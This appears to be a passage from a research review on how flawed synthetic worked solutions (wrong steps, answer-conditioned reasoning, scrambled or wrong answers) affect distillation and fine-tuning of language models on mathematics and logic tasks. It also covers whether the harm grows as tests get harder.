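The filter can also let through solutions with spreading errors if the final answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school problems. A typical problem gives relations between quantities, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and the solver has to work out a quantity from them. Because a program generates the problems, it can also check whether each step of a solution uses the right quantities.

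The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Slightly over half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or formatting error. Nearly all of those used the wrong quantity in a step, an error that a checker can detect only by comparing the solution with the problem.

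If teachers behave similarly, correct-only data will contain more bad reasoning on problems harder than those the teachers trained on. But 31.6% probably overstates the problem for ordinary mathematics. All iGSM answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so lucky correct answers are fairly common, and a model that always answers 0 scores about 15%. The check also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity happens to have the same value as the right one.

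Fine-tuning can make a model's reasoning steps less reliable even when its answers are right. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's medical reasoning before and after it was trained on worked solutions. On 784 questions that the model answered correctly both times, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% among the steps that the audit could classify. A developer who used the fine-tuned model to write training solutions for another model, and filtered them only by whether the final answer was correct, would keep those wrong steps.

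### Wrong steps with the right answer attached

To find out how much a student model learns from the solution steps, Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on problems paired with the correct answer but with steps from an unrelated problem. A model trained this way correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, but none of its written solutions was valid.

The model trained on irrelevant steps got 82%, slightly worse than the 88% that a model trained on answers alone got on the same problems. Its correct answers came mostly from short problems, which it could apparently solve without writing anything useful. Valid steps made a large difference on longer problems. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on irrelevant steps got 20%, compared with 25% for the one trained on answers alone and 99% for the one trained on valid solutions.

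Partly damaged solutions were much more useful. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in roughly the first fifth of each solution. The model trained on these got 84% at 20 operations, about the same as the model trained on clean solutions. When they scrambled a little under a third, accuracy fell to 44%, still far above the 18% from training on answers alone. A model can evidently learn a great deal from the sound part of a solution, which supports the idea that partly right solutions make useful training data.

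Valid steps don't guarantee good results either. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on questions about which events overlapped in time. Every training example had the correct answer. The models did worst when the reasoning was deliberately wrong or was a correct extract of the relevant facts from the passage. Three of the four did best with DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The types of reasoning differ in length and style as well as correctness, so the result mainly shows that correct reasoning isn't enough to make a model accurate.

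### Solutions written with the answer in view

When a teacher model fails a problem, a developer can give the model the reference answer as a hint, as in the full version of STaR. The filter then keeps any resulting solution that ends in that answer.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on solutions written by a model that was given the answer can seriously harm accuracy. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reason towards it. They kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. On MATH500, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, almost exactly the model's score before fine-tuning, while the other copy scored 78.9%.

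Both sets covered the same problems, came from the same model and passed the same filter. The solutions written with the answer in view were shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap, because the student still scored 95.0% when Lee and colleagues cut the other solutions to the same length.

The main problem seems to be that the model states the answer early and then justifies it. Lee and colleagues split the second set by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. A student trained on the 438 solutions with early answers scored 64.2%, and one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Deleting the line where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text, raised the score for the early-answer solutions to 88.8%. Solutions that state the answer early skip the search for it, which the student has to do for itself at test time. The student trained on the full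 set also failed to finish more often, giving no usable answer to 7.4% of the test problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on the ordinary solutions.

The wording of the request accounted for most of the difference. When Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer but told it to derive the result first, the student trained on its solutions scored 90.7%. Two instructions with more neutral wording led to scores of 93.7% and 94.3%.

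The damage was generally greater on harder mathematics tests: 4.9 points on GSM8K, 16.2 on MATH500 and 27.2 on AIME. Minerva Math was an exception. The student scored much lower on it than on MATH500 even when trained on ordinary solutions, but the damage was only 10.2 points. Within MATH500, the damage ranged from zero on the easiest problems to about 20 points on the two hardest levels. Lee and colleagues found no damage on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

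Few developers would use this method for every problem. When Lee and colleagues showed the answer only for problems that the model had failed, accuracy fell by 4.0 points. The drop also varies a lot between models, ranging from 1 to 30 points across eight models that were each trained on their own solutions.

The 16-point loss for Qwen3-8B is much larger than the penalties Yu and colleagues found for wrong answers. The student models and training sets differ too much for a direct comparison, but a solution that passes the filter can do more harm than many that fail it.

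### Useless steps in correct solutions

Solutions written without the answer can also contain steps that teach bad habits. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, call these spurious steps. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much, so she needs another $5. The model's solution correctly adds the gifts to get $45, but then gives the total Betty needs as 100 × 2 = $200. The remaining steps don't use the $200; they subtract 45 from half of 100 to get $5.

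The step that doubles 100 did no harm here, but a student trained on the solution may learn to write such a step before a correct one. On another problem, the student might use the wrong figure.

To test this, Setlur and colleagues inserted extra steps into correct solutions, choosing steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer but keeping the correct final answers. A student trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals. The researchers think the same effect explains why adding more of a model's own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K made results worse.

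### Training against wrong solutions

Setlur and colleagues think wrong solutions are valuable but that a student model shouldn't imitate them, because imitation would encourage more errors. They give this as a reason for their design but don't test it. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that imitation often does little harm, but it still doesn't show the student which step to avoid.

A simple alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more likely relative to another. Given a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, DPO favours every step of the correct one and discourages every step of the wrong one, including its good steps. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, DPO on randomly paired solutions did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on correct ones.

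They therefore gave credit to individual steps. The credit for a step is

credit = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

They estimated these chances by having the model complete the solution several times from each point. For example, the wrong solution about Chelsea's sugar works out the contents of each bag correctly and then miscounts the full bags. If 80% of completions succeed after the last correct step and none succeed after the miscount, the miscount gets a credit of −80 points, and the earlier steps are not penalized for it.

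The most used version of the method cuts each wrong solution off at the step where the chance of success is lowest, then uses DPO to train the model to favour a correct solution over the shortened wrong one. This matched the accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way on about eight times as many synthetic problems with correct solutions. Training on the model's own correct solutions was only as effective as doubling the data. Applying the method to bad steps in correct solutions as well further reduced errors on MATH.

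The method depends on good estimates. If the model has already memorised a bad step and usually reaches the right answer after it, the step gets too much credit. In a test on a simple path-finding task, the method gave no benefit when the researchers started from a model that had trained for too long.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, used whole wrong solutions and gave them less weight. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation, starts with ordinary fine-tuning on 78,000 correct solutions. It then uses 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, and this loss:

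loss = −log p(correct solution) / its length + 0.8 × log p(wrong solution) / its length

The first term rewards the student for making the correct solution more likely, and the second rewards it for making the wrong one less likely. With a factor of 0 instead of 0.8, this would be fine-tuning on correct solutions alone. With a factor of 1 and a high learning rate, training collapsed, as both solutions became much less likely and accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues attribute such collapses to the similarity between correct and wrong solutions, since making the wrong one less likely can also make the correct one less likely.

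The student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 45.8% on five mathematics tests after five passes over the correct solutions and 49.5% after the second stage. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.9% to 28.1%. Accuracy had levelled off by the fifth pass, so more training on the same correct solutions probably wouldn't have given the same gain. When both methods started from a weaker version of the student, this one averaged 48.3% and DPO averaged 47.2%.

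These results suggest that developers who discard wrong solutions lose useful information. The results don't show that training against wrong solutions is better than imitating them, because Xu and colleagues didn't test a student model that imitated them. Training against wrong solutions also takes more care, since a poorly chosen learning rate can ruin the model.

### What a test of error types would have to control

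No experiment so far gives a clear ranking of ordinary mistakes by the harm they do. A good test would use the same problems in every training set, with one solution to each, and change only the kind of error. The solutions would need similar lengths and the same teacher, because both length and style affect the student. An early mistake affects more of the solution than a late one, so the test would also have to vary the error's position separately from its kind.

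The variety of the errors also matters. A model can learn a mistake as a rule if every solution contains the same sort of mistake, but when the mistakes are all different, the correct step may still be the most common one in the data, as with Pythia's digits.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* meets some of these conditions, because its script can add any of six kinds of error to the same GSM8K solutions. One kind gives a wrong result for a calculation, such as 6 × 2 = 10.41722, and another brings in a number that isn't in the problem. The researchers didn't use a language model to carry each error through the later steps, because it might have added its own mistakes. They also built three-line solutions from random numbers, with either correct or incorrect sums, to show how much a student learns from the form of a solution alone.

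The script finds and changes an equation, so it can't easily produce a misread question or a bad plan. To study those, researchers would have to take wrong solutions from a real teacher, label the first mistake in each, and pair each solution with a correct one from the same teacher to the same problem. People don't always agree on what counts as a mistake when labeling. In a trial of the grading for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat errors in exploratory reasoning, which is very common in the long solutions of current reasoning models.

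## Whether the harm keeps rising as tests get harder

Chen and colleagues guessed that wrong solutions did no visible harm on SVAMP and ASDiv because those tests were too easy. If they are right, the harm should keep growing on tests harder than GSM8K. The simplest way to check is to train one student on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then give both increasingly hard tests. This keeps the teacher, the training data and the student model fixed while the test changes.

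The harm doesn't rise steadily with test difficulty in the experiments that allow this comparison. The harm from ordinary wrong solutions shows no clear trend. In the one experiment with finely graded difficulty, which used damaged solutions, the harm rises and then falls.

### Five tests from one experiment

Yu and colleagues gave their four students the same five mathematics tests. The table shows the penalty for wrong-only training on each test, averaged over the students, with the lowest and highest individual penalties in brackets. The tests are ordered from easiest to hardest by the students' average score (in %) after correct-only training with the standard loss.

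| Test | Correct-only score | Penalty, standard loss | Penalty, alternative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 66.1 | 2.1 (0.0 to 5.2) | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.5) |
| AMC 2023 | 41.1 | 1.5 (−2.8 to 4.7) | 3.1 (0.8 to 4.1) |
| OlympiadBench | 29.1 | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.9) | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) |
| Minerva Math | 27.9 | 1.2 (0.1 to 1.8) | 1.4 (−0.4 to 3.0) |
| AIME 2024 | 8.0 | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.3) | −0.8 (−3.0 to 0.4) |

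With the standard loss, the accuracy penalty from training on wrong solutions is largest on the easiest test, and there is none on the hardest. With the alternative loss, the penalty is largest on AMC 2023, and student models did slightly better on AIME 2024 after training on wrong solutions.

These averages depend heavily on individual students. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.2 points on MATH with the standard loss, while the three Qwen students lost an average of 1.0. With the alternative loss, the Llama model scored 1 point higher on MATH after training on wrong solutions. Because its result changes this much with the loss function, the 5.2-point drop is weak evidence about the effect of the test's difficulty.

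The small tests are also imprecise. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, so the 3.1-point penalty on AMC is little more than one problem. Averaging over 16 attempts at each problem removes much of the luck in a single attempt, but not the luck in which problems the test contains. MATH, with a sample of 2,000 problems, gives the most reliable figures.

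This noise could hide a small rise in harm with difficulty, but a large one is unlikely. Across the four students and two losses, the penalty was smaller on AIME 2024 than on MATH in six of eight comparisons. There was no average penalty on the newer AIME 2026, where the four students averaged 5.5% after correct-only training and 5.6% after wrong-only training with the standard loss, and 6.2% and 7.1% with the alternative loss.

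The penalty doesn't rise with difficulty as a share of the gain from fine-tuning either. Percentage points alone could understate the harm on hard tests, where fine-tuning helps less. Correct-only training with the standard loss added 32 points on MATH and only 5 on AIME 2024. The penalty is about 6% of that gain on MATH and AMC, 8% on Minerva Math, 2% on OlympiadBench and zero on AIME.

Training probably tends to improve accuracy less on harder problems. *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with adding the same problems and solutions to an earlier stage of training. Both methods improved accuracy most on easy problems and less as difficulty increased, whether the training problems were easy or hard. Wrong solutions therefore usually have a smaller gain to reduce on a hard test.

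### Larger penalties from weaker teachers

Penalties of one or two points make the tests hard to rank. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found larger penalties in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* because they chose teachers weaker than the students. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Each wrote one solution to every training problem, and the problems came from the three hardest of MATH's five levels.

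The table shows the penalty for wrong-only training. The tests are again ordered by the students' average correct-only score, from 81% on MATH500 to 37% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (1.5B teacher) | Qwen2.5-14B (7B teacher) | Qwen2.5-32B (14B teacher) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
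| OlympiadBench | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Minerva Math | 1.8 | 4.4 | −1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPQA | −2.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 | −0.7 |

AMC has by far the largest penalties, but it is neither the easiest nor the hardest test. Each AMC penalty has a standard error of about 11 points because each student attempted each of the 40 problems only once. Among the other four tests, the average penalty is no larger on the harder ones.

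The other figures are uncertain too. The paper gives two sets of scores for the 14B student trained on all of the 7B teacher's solutions, presumably from separate runs, and the two sets differ by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the mathematics tests.

The correct-only and wrong-only sets had no problems in common, because the teacher wrote only one solution to each problem. They also differed in size, and the wrong-only set was probably much smaller, since the 14B teacher solved 81% of MATH500. These differences affect how large the penalties are, but they matter less for comparing tests, because the same two students took all five.

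The weakest teacher, a model with 0.5 billion parameters that solved only 32% of MATH500, did the most damage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 60.2% on MATH500 before training, 69.2% after training on this teacher's correct solutions and 52.0% after training on all its solutions. The penalty for unfiltered data was therefore 17.2 points, nearly six standard errors from zero. The penalty was smaller on the three harder tests, at 7.5 points on AMC, 13.0 on OlympiadBench and 9.6 on Minerva Math.

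The proportional loss, however, was larger on OlympiadBench than on the easier MATH500. The student trained on unfiltered solutions scored 44% lower than the one trained on correct solutions on OlympiadBench, and 25% lower on MATH500. But the proportional loss was only 26% on Minerva Math and 18% on AMC, so it doesn't rise steadily with difficulty either.

A test's difficulty also depends on the student. Wrong-only training hurt the 7B student slightly more on MATH500 than on OlympiadBench. The 32B student scored 83.8% on MATH500 after correct-only training and 83.2% after wrong-only training, a penalty of 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 points on OlympiadBench. The difference between those penalties is well within chance, and the larger student also had a better teacher, but a smaller penalty on MATH500 would be expected if that test were becoming too easy to show harm. GSM8K is already easy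 for strong current models, so repeating the 2024 experiment with one of them would require harder tests.

### Logic puzzles of increasing size

Benchmarks such as MATH and Minerva Math differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by generating puzzles of a single type and varying the number of people in them.

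In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In one example, Ella says that Ella or Penelope is a knight. Penelope says that Ella is a knave if and only if Penelope is a knight. Ella can't be a knight, because Penelope's statement would then be false if Penelope were a knight and true if Penelope were a knave. So Ella is a knave and her statement is false, which means Penelope is a knave too.

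Each additional person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of the puzzles with two people, 42% with three and 1% with eight.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on five-person puzzles, with wrong answers to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them, and tested it on puzzles of other sizes. They made an answer wrong by switching the roles of one to five people, with the number chosen at random. When at most half the answers were wrong, training still improved accuracy across puzzle sizes. When all were wrong, training didn't improve accuracy on five-person puzzles, and the harm extended to other sizes, notably the easier puzzles with two to four people.

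This is the opposite of what the difficulty explanation predicts, but the model could hardly have got worse at eight-person puzzles. The result still shows that training on wrong answers to hard problems can harm performance on easier ones.

The way the researchers made the wrong answers may explain why the model still improved when half the answers were wrong. A wrong answer switches three of the five roles on average, so 70% of the roles in the training data are still right when half the answers are wrong. When all the answers are wrong, only 40% of the roles are right, which is worse than a coin toss.

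Llama3-8B improved even when every answer in the training data was wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct in those answers. Fewer than half of the roles were correct, so some of the gain may instead have come from learning the required answer format. The model solved almost no three-person puzzles before training, and random guessing in the right format would solve one in eight.

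The main limitation is that these training examples contained only answers, without reasoning. A wrong worked solution can still contain many correct steps, so the experiment can't show how much harm such solutions do or how that harm varies with difficulty.

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on solutions whose reasoning they had damaged, either by replacing one step with a step from another puzzle or by shuffling all the steps. Accuracy still rose during training, but it rose more slowly and stayed lower than with intact solutions. Shuffling did more harm than replacing a step. The damaged solutions kept their correct final answers, so a filter that checks only final answers would have accepted them.

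### Harm that rises and then falls

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, the artificial grade-school math problems, to vary how much they corrupted the solution steps and how many operations the test problems required. They trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

The table shows how many points lower a model scored when the steps in its training solutions were damaged. In three of the training sets, the researchers scrambled the opening part of every solution. In the fourth, they replaced all the steps with those from an unrelated problem. The final answers in all four sets were correct.

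| Operations | Accuracy with intact steps | 21% scrambled | 29% scrambled | 45% scrambled | Unrelated steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 63.4 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 24.4 | 66.1 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.3 | 23.9 | 55.9 | 78.9 |
| 20 | 83.3 | −0.6 | 39.8 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| 23 | 58.0 | −2.1 | 30.2 | 43.0 | 40.6 |

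Scrambling 29% of each solution did not lower accuracy on problems with five operations, but lowered it by 24 points at 15 operations, 40 at 20, and 30 at 23. More severe corruption did harm on easier problems. Solutions with unrelated steps lowered accuracy by 34 points at eight operations, and the loss peaked at around 14 operations.

The loss in accuracy shrinks on the hardest tests because the model trained on intact solutions also starts to fail. The exact figures at 23 operations are uncertain, since three models trained on intact solutions scored between 47% and 59%. But with 29% scrambled, the loss is smaller at 23 operations than at 20, whichever of the three is the baseline.

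Problems with more than 15 operations were also longer than any in training, so the decline could partly reflect unfamiliar lengths. Unfamiliar lengths can't explain the rise from 5 to 15 operations, because all those lengths appeared in training.

Whether harm appears to rise with difficulty in this experiment depends on which tests are compared. The harm is greater at 15 operations than at 5, but smaller at 23 than at 20. Ordinary benchmarks may have a similar problem, since SVAMP may be too easy to show much harm and AIME too hard for a small student model.

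In Lee and colleagues' study, solutions written with the answer in view also did more harm on harder MATH500 problems. Those solutions had correct final answers too, so both results concern bad steps that a filter checking only final answers would miss.

Harm from ordinary wrong solutions may not follow the same curve. Scrambled text is unlike a teacher's mistakes, and Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so their models had no earlier mathematical skill to draw on. Scrambling only 21% of each solution caused no clear harm at any difficulty. If the mostly sound solutions in Yu and colleagues' experiment are comparable to these mildly scrambled ones, they might not produce a trend on any set of tests.

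### What Countdown adds

Countdown, with penalties of 16 to 20 points, is the main evidence that wrong solutions do much more harm on some tests than on others. Countdown was hard for the students before training, but it also has strict rules, such as using each given number exactly once. The wrong solutions may therefore have taught the students to break the rules.

Chandra and colleagues' data selection makes this unlikely. They kept a wrong Countdown solution only if its final answer followed the task's rules but missed the target, so students trained on these solutions were given no final answers that reused a number or left one out.

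The fine-tuning data included thousands of solutions that ended with the wrong total, which could train a model to stop at an answer that is close but wrong, however hard the problem is.

Countdown's difficulty levels could help separate the effect of such a habit from the effect of difficulty. Three numbers and the four basic operations give 68 possible expressions, while four numbers give 1,170, if expressions that are always equal count as one. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model made frequent calculation errors on puzzles of both sizes, but gave expressions that missed the target much more often with four numbers.

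If difficulty causes the large penalty, the penalty should be much smaller on three-number problems, at least for a student that solves most of them after correct-only training. If the cause is a habit of accepting near misses, accuracy should drop on three-number problems too. The overall Countdown scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they combine both problem sizes.

### An experiment that could settle it

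A decisive experiment would start with one type of problem at many levels of difficulty. The levels should range from one where a student trained on correct solutions scores about 95% to one where it scores about 5%. With a narrower range, the experiment could miss the rise or the fall in harm.

The teacher would write many solutions to each training problem, and the researchers would keep only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. They could then build training sets from the same problems, with one solution to each, in which 0, 25, 50 or 100% of the solutions are wrong. This leaves out problems the teacher always or never solves, but it keeps the size of the set and the mix of problems fixed.

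The training problems should come from every difficulty level in the test. Otherwise, the hardest test problems would also be the least familiar to the model, as they were in the iGSM experiment. A separate experiment could compare training with wrong solutions only on easy problems to training with them only on hard problems, to show whether the difficulty of those problems matters.

The tests would have to be much larger than the usual competition sets. Suppose one student is right and the other wrong on 15% of the problems at each level. With n problems per level and one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference between the penalties at two levels is

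standard error = √(0.30 / n)

With 30 problems per level, as many as in AIME, the sampling error is 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point, so that a 2-point difference would be detectable, takes about 3,000 problems per level. The full MATH test has only 5,000 problems across its five levels.

Programs that generate problems, like those behind iGSM and the logic puzzles, can supply that many, and the student is less likely to have seen the problems before. Havrilla and Iyer chose algorithmic tasks for their noise experiments partly because such tasks are rare in pretraining text. The solutions would still have to come from a real teacher, since scrambled steps and randomly switched answers don't resemble a teacher's mistakes.

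Each training set would also need several runs with different random seeds. If scores vary by about 1 point between runs, five runs on each of two training sets give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the penalty, not counting the uncertainty from the test problems.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the experiment with a stronger student. If the penalty peaks at a middle level for the first student and at a harder level for the stronger one, the penalty depends on how hard the test is for each student. If it peaks at the same level for both, a better explanation would be something about those problems, such as their length or the amount of searching they need.

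## Why an easy test may show no harm

Wrong solutions could damage a student model without lowering its score on an easy test, for at least four reasons. The test may be saturated, so that training data of any quality hardly changes the score. The right answer may be so much more probable than the alternatives that it can lose some probability without affecting the score. Easy problems may have too few steps for extra errors to add up. The same damage may also lower accuracy by fewer percentage points when accuracy is high.

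Saturation best explains the 2024 experiment. The other explanations probably matter in some experiments, but each needs an extra assumption to account for the 2024 result. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers to show how the explanations work.

### Saturation

A student that can already solve a type of problem may only need to learn how to present its answer. A few examples are enough for that, and it may hardly matter whether they are right. Suppose two tests have 100 problems each:

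| | Easier test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved after training on any solutions | 70 | 30 |
| Solved only after training on good solutions | 5 | 45 |
| Not solved after either | 25 | 25 |
| Score after correct-only training | 75 | 75 |
| Score if wrong solutions cost a fifth of the second group | 74 | 66 |

The student scores 75 on both tests after training on only correct solutions, but wrong solutions lower its score by 1 point on the easier test and 9 on the harder one. The drop depends on how many problems the student needs the training data to solve, which can't be determined from the score alone.

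If this is right, extra correct solutions should also have little effect on a test score that wrong solutions don't change. The learning curves that Chen and colleagues measured on SVAMP and ASDiv are nearly flat. In one series, they left duplicate programs in the data and increased the number of correct programs per question from two to 36 (from 14,911 to 268,003 solutions in total). The GSM8K score rose from 67.0% to 72.7%, while the average on the easier sets rose from 71.7% to 71.9%.

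More GSM8K solutions no longer raised average accuracy on the easier sets, but solutions to MATH problems did. The average reached 77.5% when Chen and colleagues also added solutions to TAL-SCQ5K, a collection of mathematics problems from primary to high school.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* gives separate evidence that a student can learn the format from very few examples, even wrong ones. It fine-tunes OLMo-2-1B on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions to GSM8K problems and training rewards those with right answers. The model scored 69.30%, compared with 35.00% for reinforcement learning alone and 60.71% when the fine-tuning instead used thousands of intact GSM8K solutions. The grader accepted only answers in an exact format, so learning the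 format raised the score a lot.

The same experiment shows that wrong examples can do harm even if they teach little besides format. Before reinforcement learning, students trained on false sums scored up to 16.5 points lower on GSM8K than students trained on true ones. GSM8K was far from saturated for this small model, so the result doesn't contradict the explanation.

### Wrong answers in the tests

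Faulty questions or reference answers can also make a benchmark insensitive to changes in a model's accuracy. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Then they corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks.

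In one SVAMP question, someone has 86 candies and 14 bags of cookies, with 28 cookies split equally among the bags. The solver has to find the number of bags. The reference answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag, instead of 14. A GSM8K question begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to twenty.

| | SVAMP | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions checked | 300 | 300 |
| Removed as badly written | 27 | 26 |
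| Given a new answer | 3 | 1 |
| Average errors per model, original questions | 18.8 | 10.1 |
| Average errors per model, cleaned questions | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Share of errors due to the benchmark | 77% | 48% |

The introduction to Vendrow and colleagues' paper gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%, but the paper's table lists 27 faulty questions out of 300. The two benchmarks have about the same number of faulty questions, but these lowered the models' scores by 4.8 points on SVAMP and only 1.6 on GSM8K. The models evidently still gave the expected answer on most of the faulty GSM8K questions. The counts are lower bounds, since Vendrow and colleagues didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses their GSM8K annotations to compare automatic ways of finding invalid questions, and no single method found all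 of them.

Faulty questions limit how high a score can go, but they hide little of a penalty. If a grader marks 5% of the questions wrong whatever the student writes, a loss of 3 points on the sound questions appears as a loss of 2.85. They can't explain the plateau in the 2024 experiment either. The student failed about 27% of SVAMP and ASDiv, several times the share that faulty answers cost the models on SVAMP. (Vendrow and colleagues didn't check ASDiv, but SVAMP's authors made its problems from ASDiv's.)

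The test's errors matter more for strong students. The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested failed 6.3% of the original SVAMP questions but only 1.6% of the cleaned ones, so most of the apparent room for improvement wasn't real. This ceiling limits how far a strong student's score can rise, but the score could still fall a long way if wrong solutions damaged the student's ability to solve such problems.

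Faulty reference answers can also make an easy test look hard. GSM-HARD is a copy of GSM8K with larger numbers, and one of Chen and colleagues' student models scored 54.8% on it, against 70.3% on GSM8K. Some of GSM-HARD's reference answers were impractical, such as a fraction where the question asks for a number of objects. The references had been calculated without rounding, and when Chen and colleagues graded the student's unrounded results, its score rose to 63.3%. Of the 50 remaining failures they checked, 25 had wrong reference answers, and they estimated that such errors could explain the rest of the gap. A researcher who ranked tests by failure rate would consider GSM-HARD much harder than GSM8K, and might be puzzled if wrong solutions in the training data did no more harm on it.

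### When the right answer is far ahead

A model that always gives its most probable answer still gets a problem right as long as the correct answer remains the most probable. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions can lower the correct answer's probability without changing the output, and this is most likely when the wrong solutions all reach different answers.

Take the ASDiv problem about a boy who plans 98 goal kicks and takes 43 and then 36. The right answer is 19, and a student that gets it wrong has probably made some random slip. The GSM8K problem about the dance class has an obvious trap, because taking 25% of the whole class instead of the remaining students leads to 55 instead of 60. Suppose a student's probabilities change as follows when its training set includes wrong solutions:

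| Problem | Answer | Correct-only data | Unfiltered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal kicks | 19 (right) | 80% | 60% |
| Goal kicks | Likeliest wrong answer | 2% | 4% |
| Dance class | 60 (right) | 45% | 40% |
| Dance class | 55 (wrong) | 40% | 46% |

The right answer to the easy problem has lost 20 percentage points of probability, but the student still gives it. On the hard problem, the right answer has lost only 5 points, and the student switches to the wrong one.

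The result depends on how the researchers test the student. If the student draws an answer at random according to these probabilities, its expected score falls by 20 points on the easy problem and by 5 on the hard one, so the easy problem now shows more harm. Yu and colleagues tested their students on mathematics in roughly this way, sampling 16 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1.0, so that the student drew each token with the probability it had given it. Their penalties therefore can't have been small because the right answer remained much more probable than any wrong one.

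A student that always picks the most likely next token may not reach its most likely final answer. Many solutions can lead to that answer, and the one the student produces token by token may not be among them. A majority vote over many samples comes closer to the argument's assumption that the student gives its most likely answer.

### What noisy-label theory adds

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, consider a classifier that chooses one of K labels and is trained on data with some wrong labels. If the true label of every example is certain, mislabelling leaves the best classifier unchanged exactly when the true label remains more common than any single wrong one. *LiLAW* (2025), which describes a method for training on noisy data, relies on the same condition and notes that it can hold when more than half the labels are wrong.

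With ten possible labels and evenly spread mistakes, the true label remains the most common until 90% of examples are mislabelled, which fits the results for Pythia's noisy digits. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that the threshold rises to 99.9% with 1,000 labels. Mistakes that favour one wrong label are much more dangerous, because that label can outnumber the true one at a far lower error rate.

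Zhu and colleagues also measure how much of the lead survives. When the true label is certain, their measure, called relative signal strength, is

strength = share of the true label − share of the most common wrong label

with both shares taken from the noisy data. If 60% of the labels for some kind of example are right, 30% are one wrong label and 10% another, the strength is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If a wrong label is ahead, Zhu and colleagues set the strength to zero, and more data won't help. Their bounds on the error imply that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/strength². At a strength of 0.3, that is about 11 times as much as with clean labels. So a right answer that is only narrowly ahead may still lose when training data are limited.

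People's mistakes may be spread widely enough across the wrong labels for the correct label to remain the most common, even though the spread isn't even. In one set of labels that people gave to small photographs, about 40% were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label was more common than the correct one for at most about 4% of the images.

When applied to worked solutions, the theory makes more sense if each step counts as a label, rather than the final answer. A wrong solution can contain many right steps, and its mistakes may differ from those in other solutions. If the final answer were the label, training only on wrong solutions should severely lower accuracy, because the right answer to a training problem would never appear. But Yu and colleagues' student models improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on.

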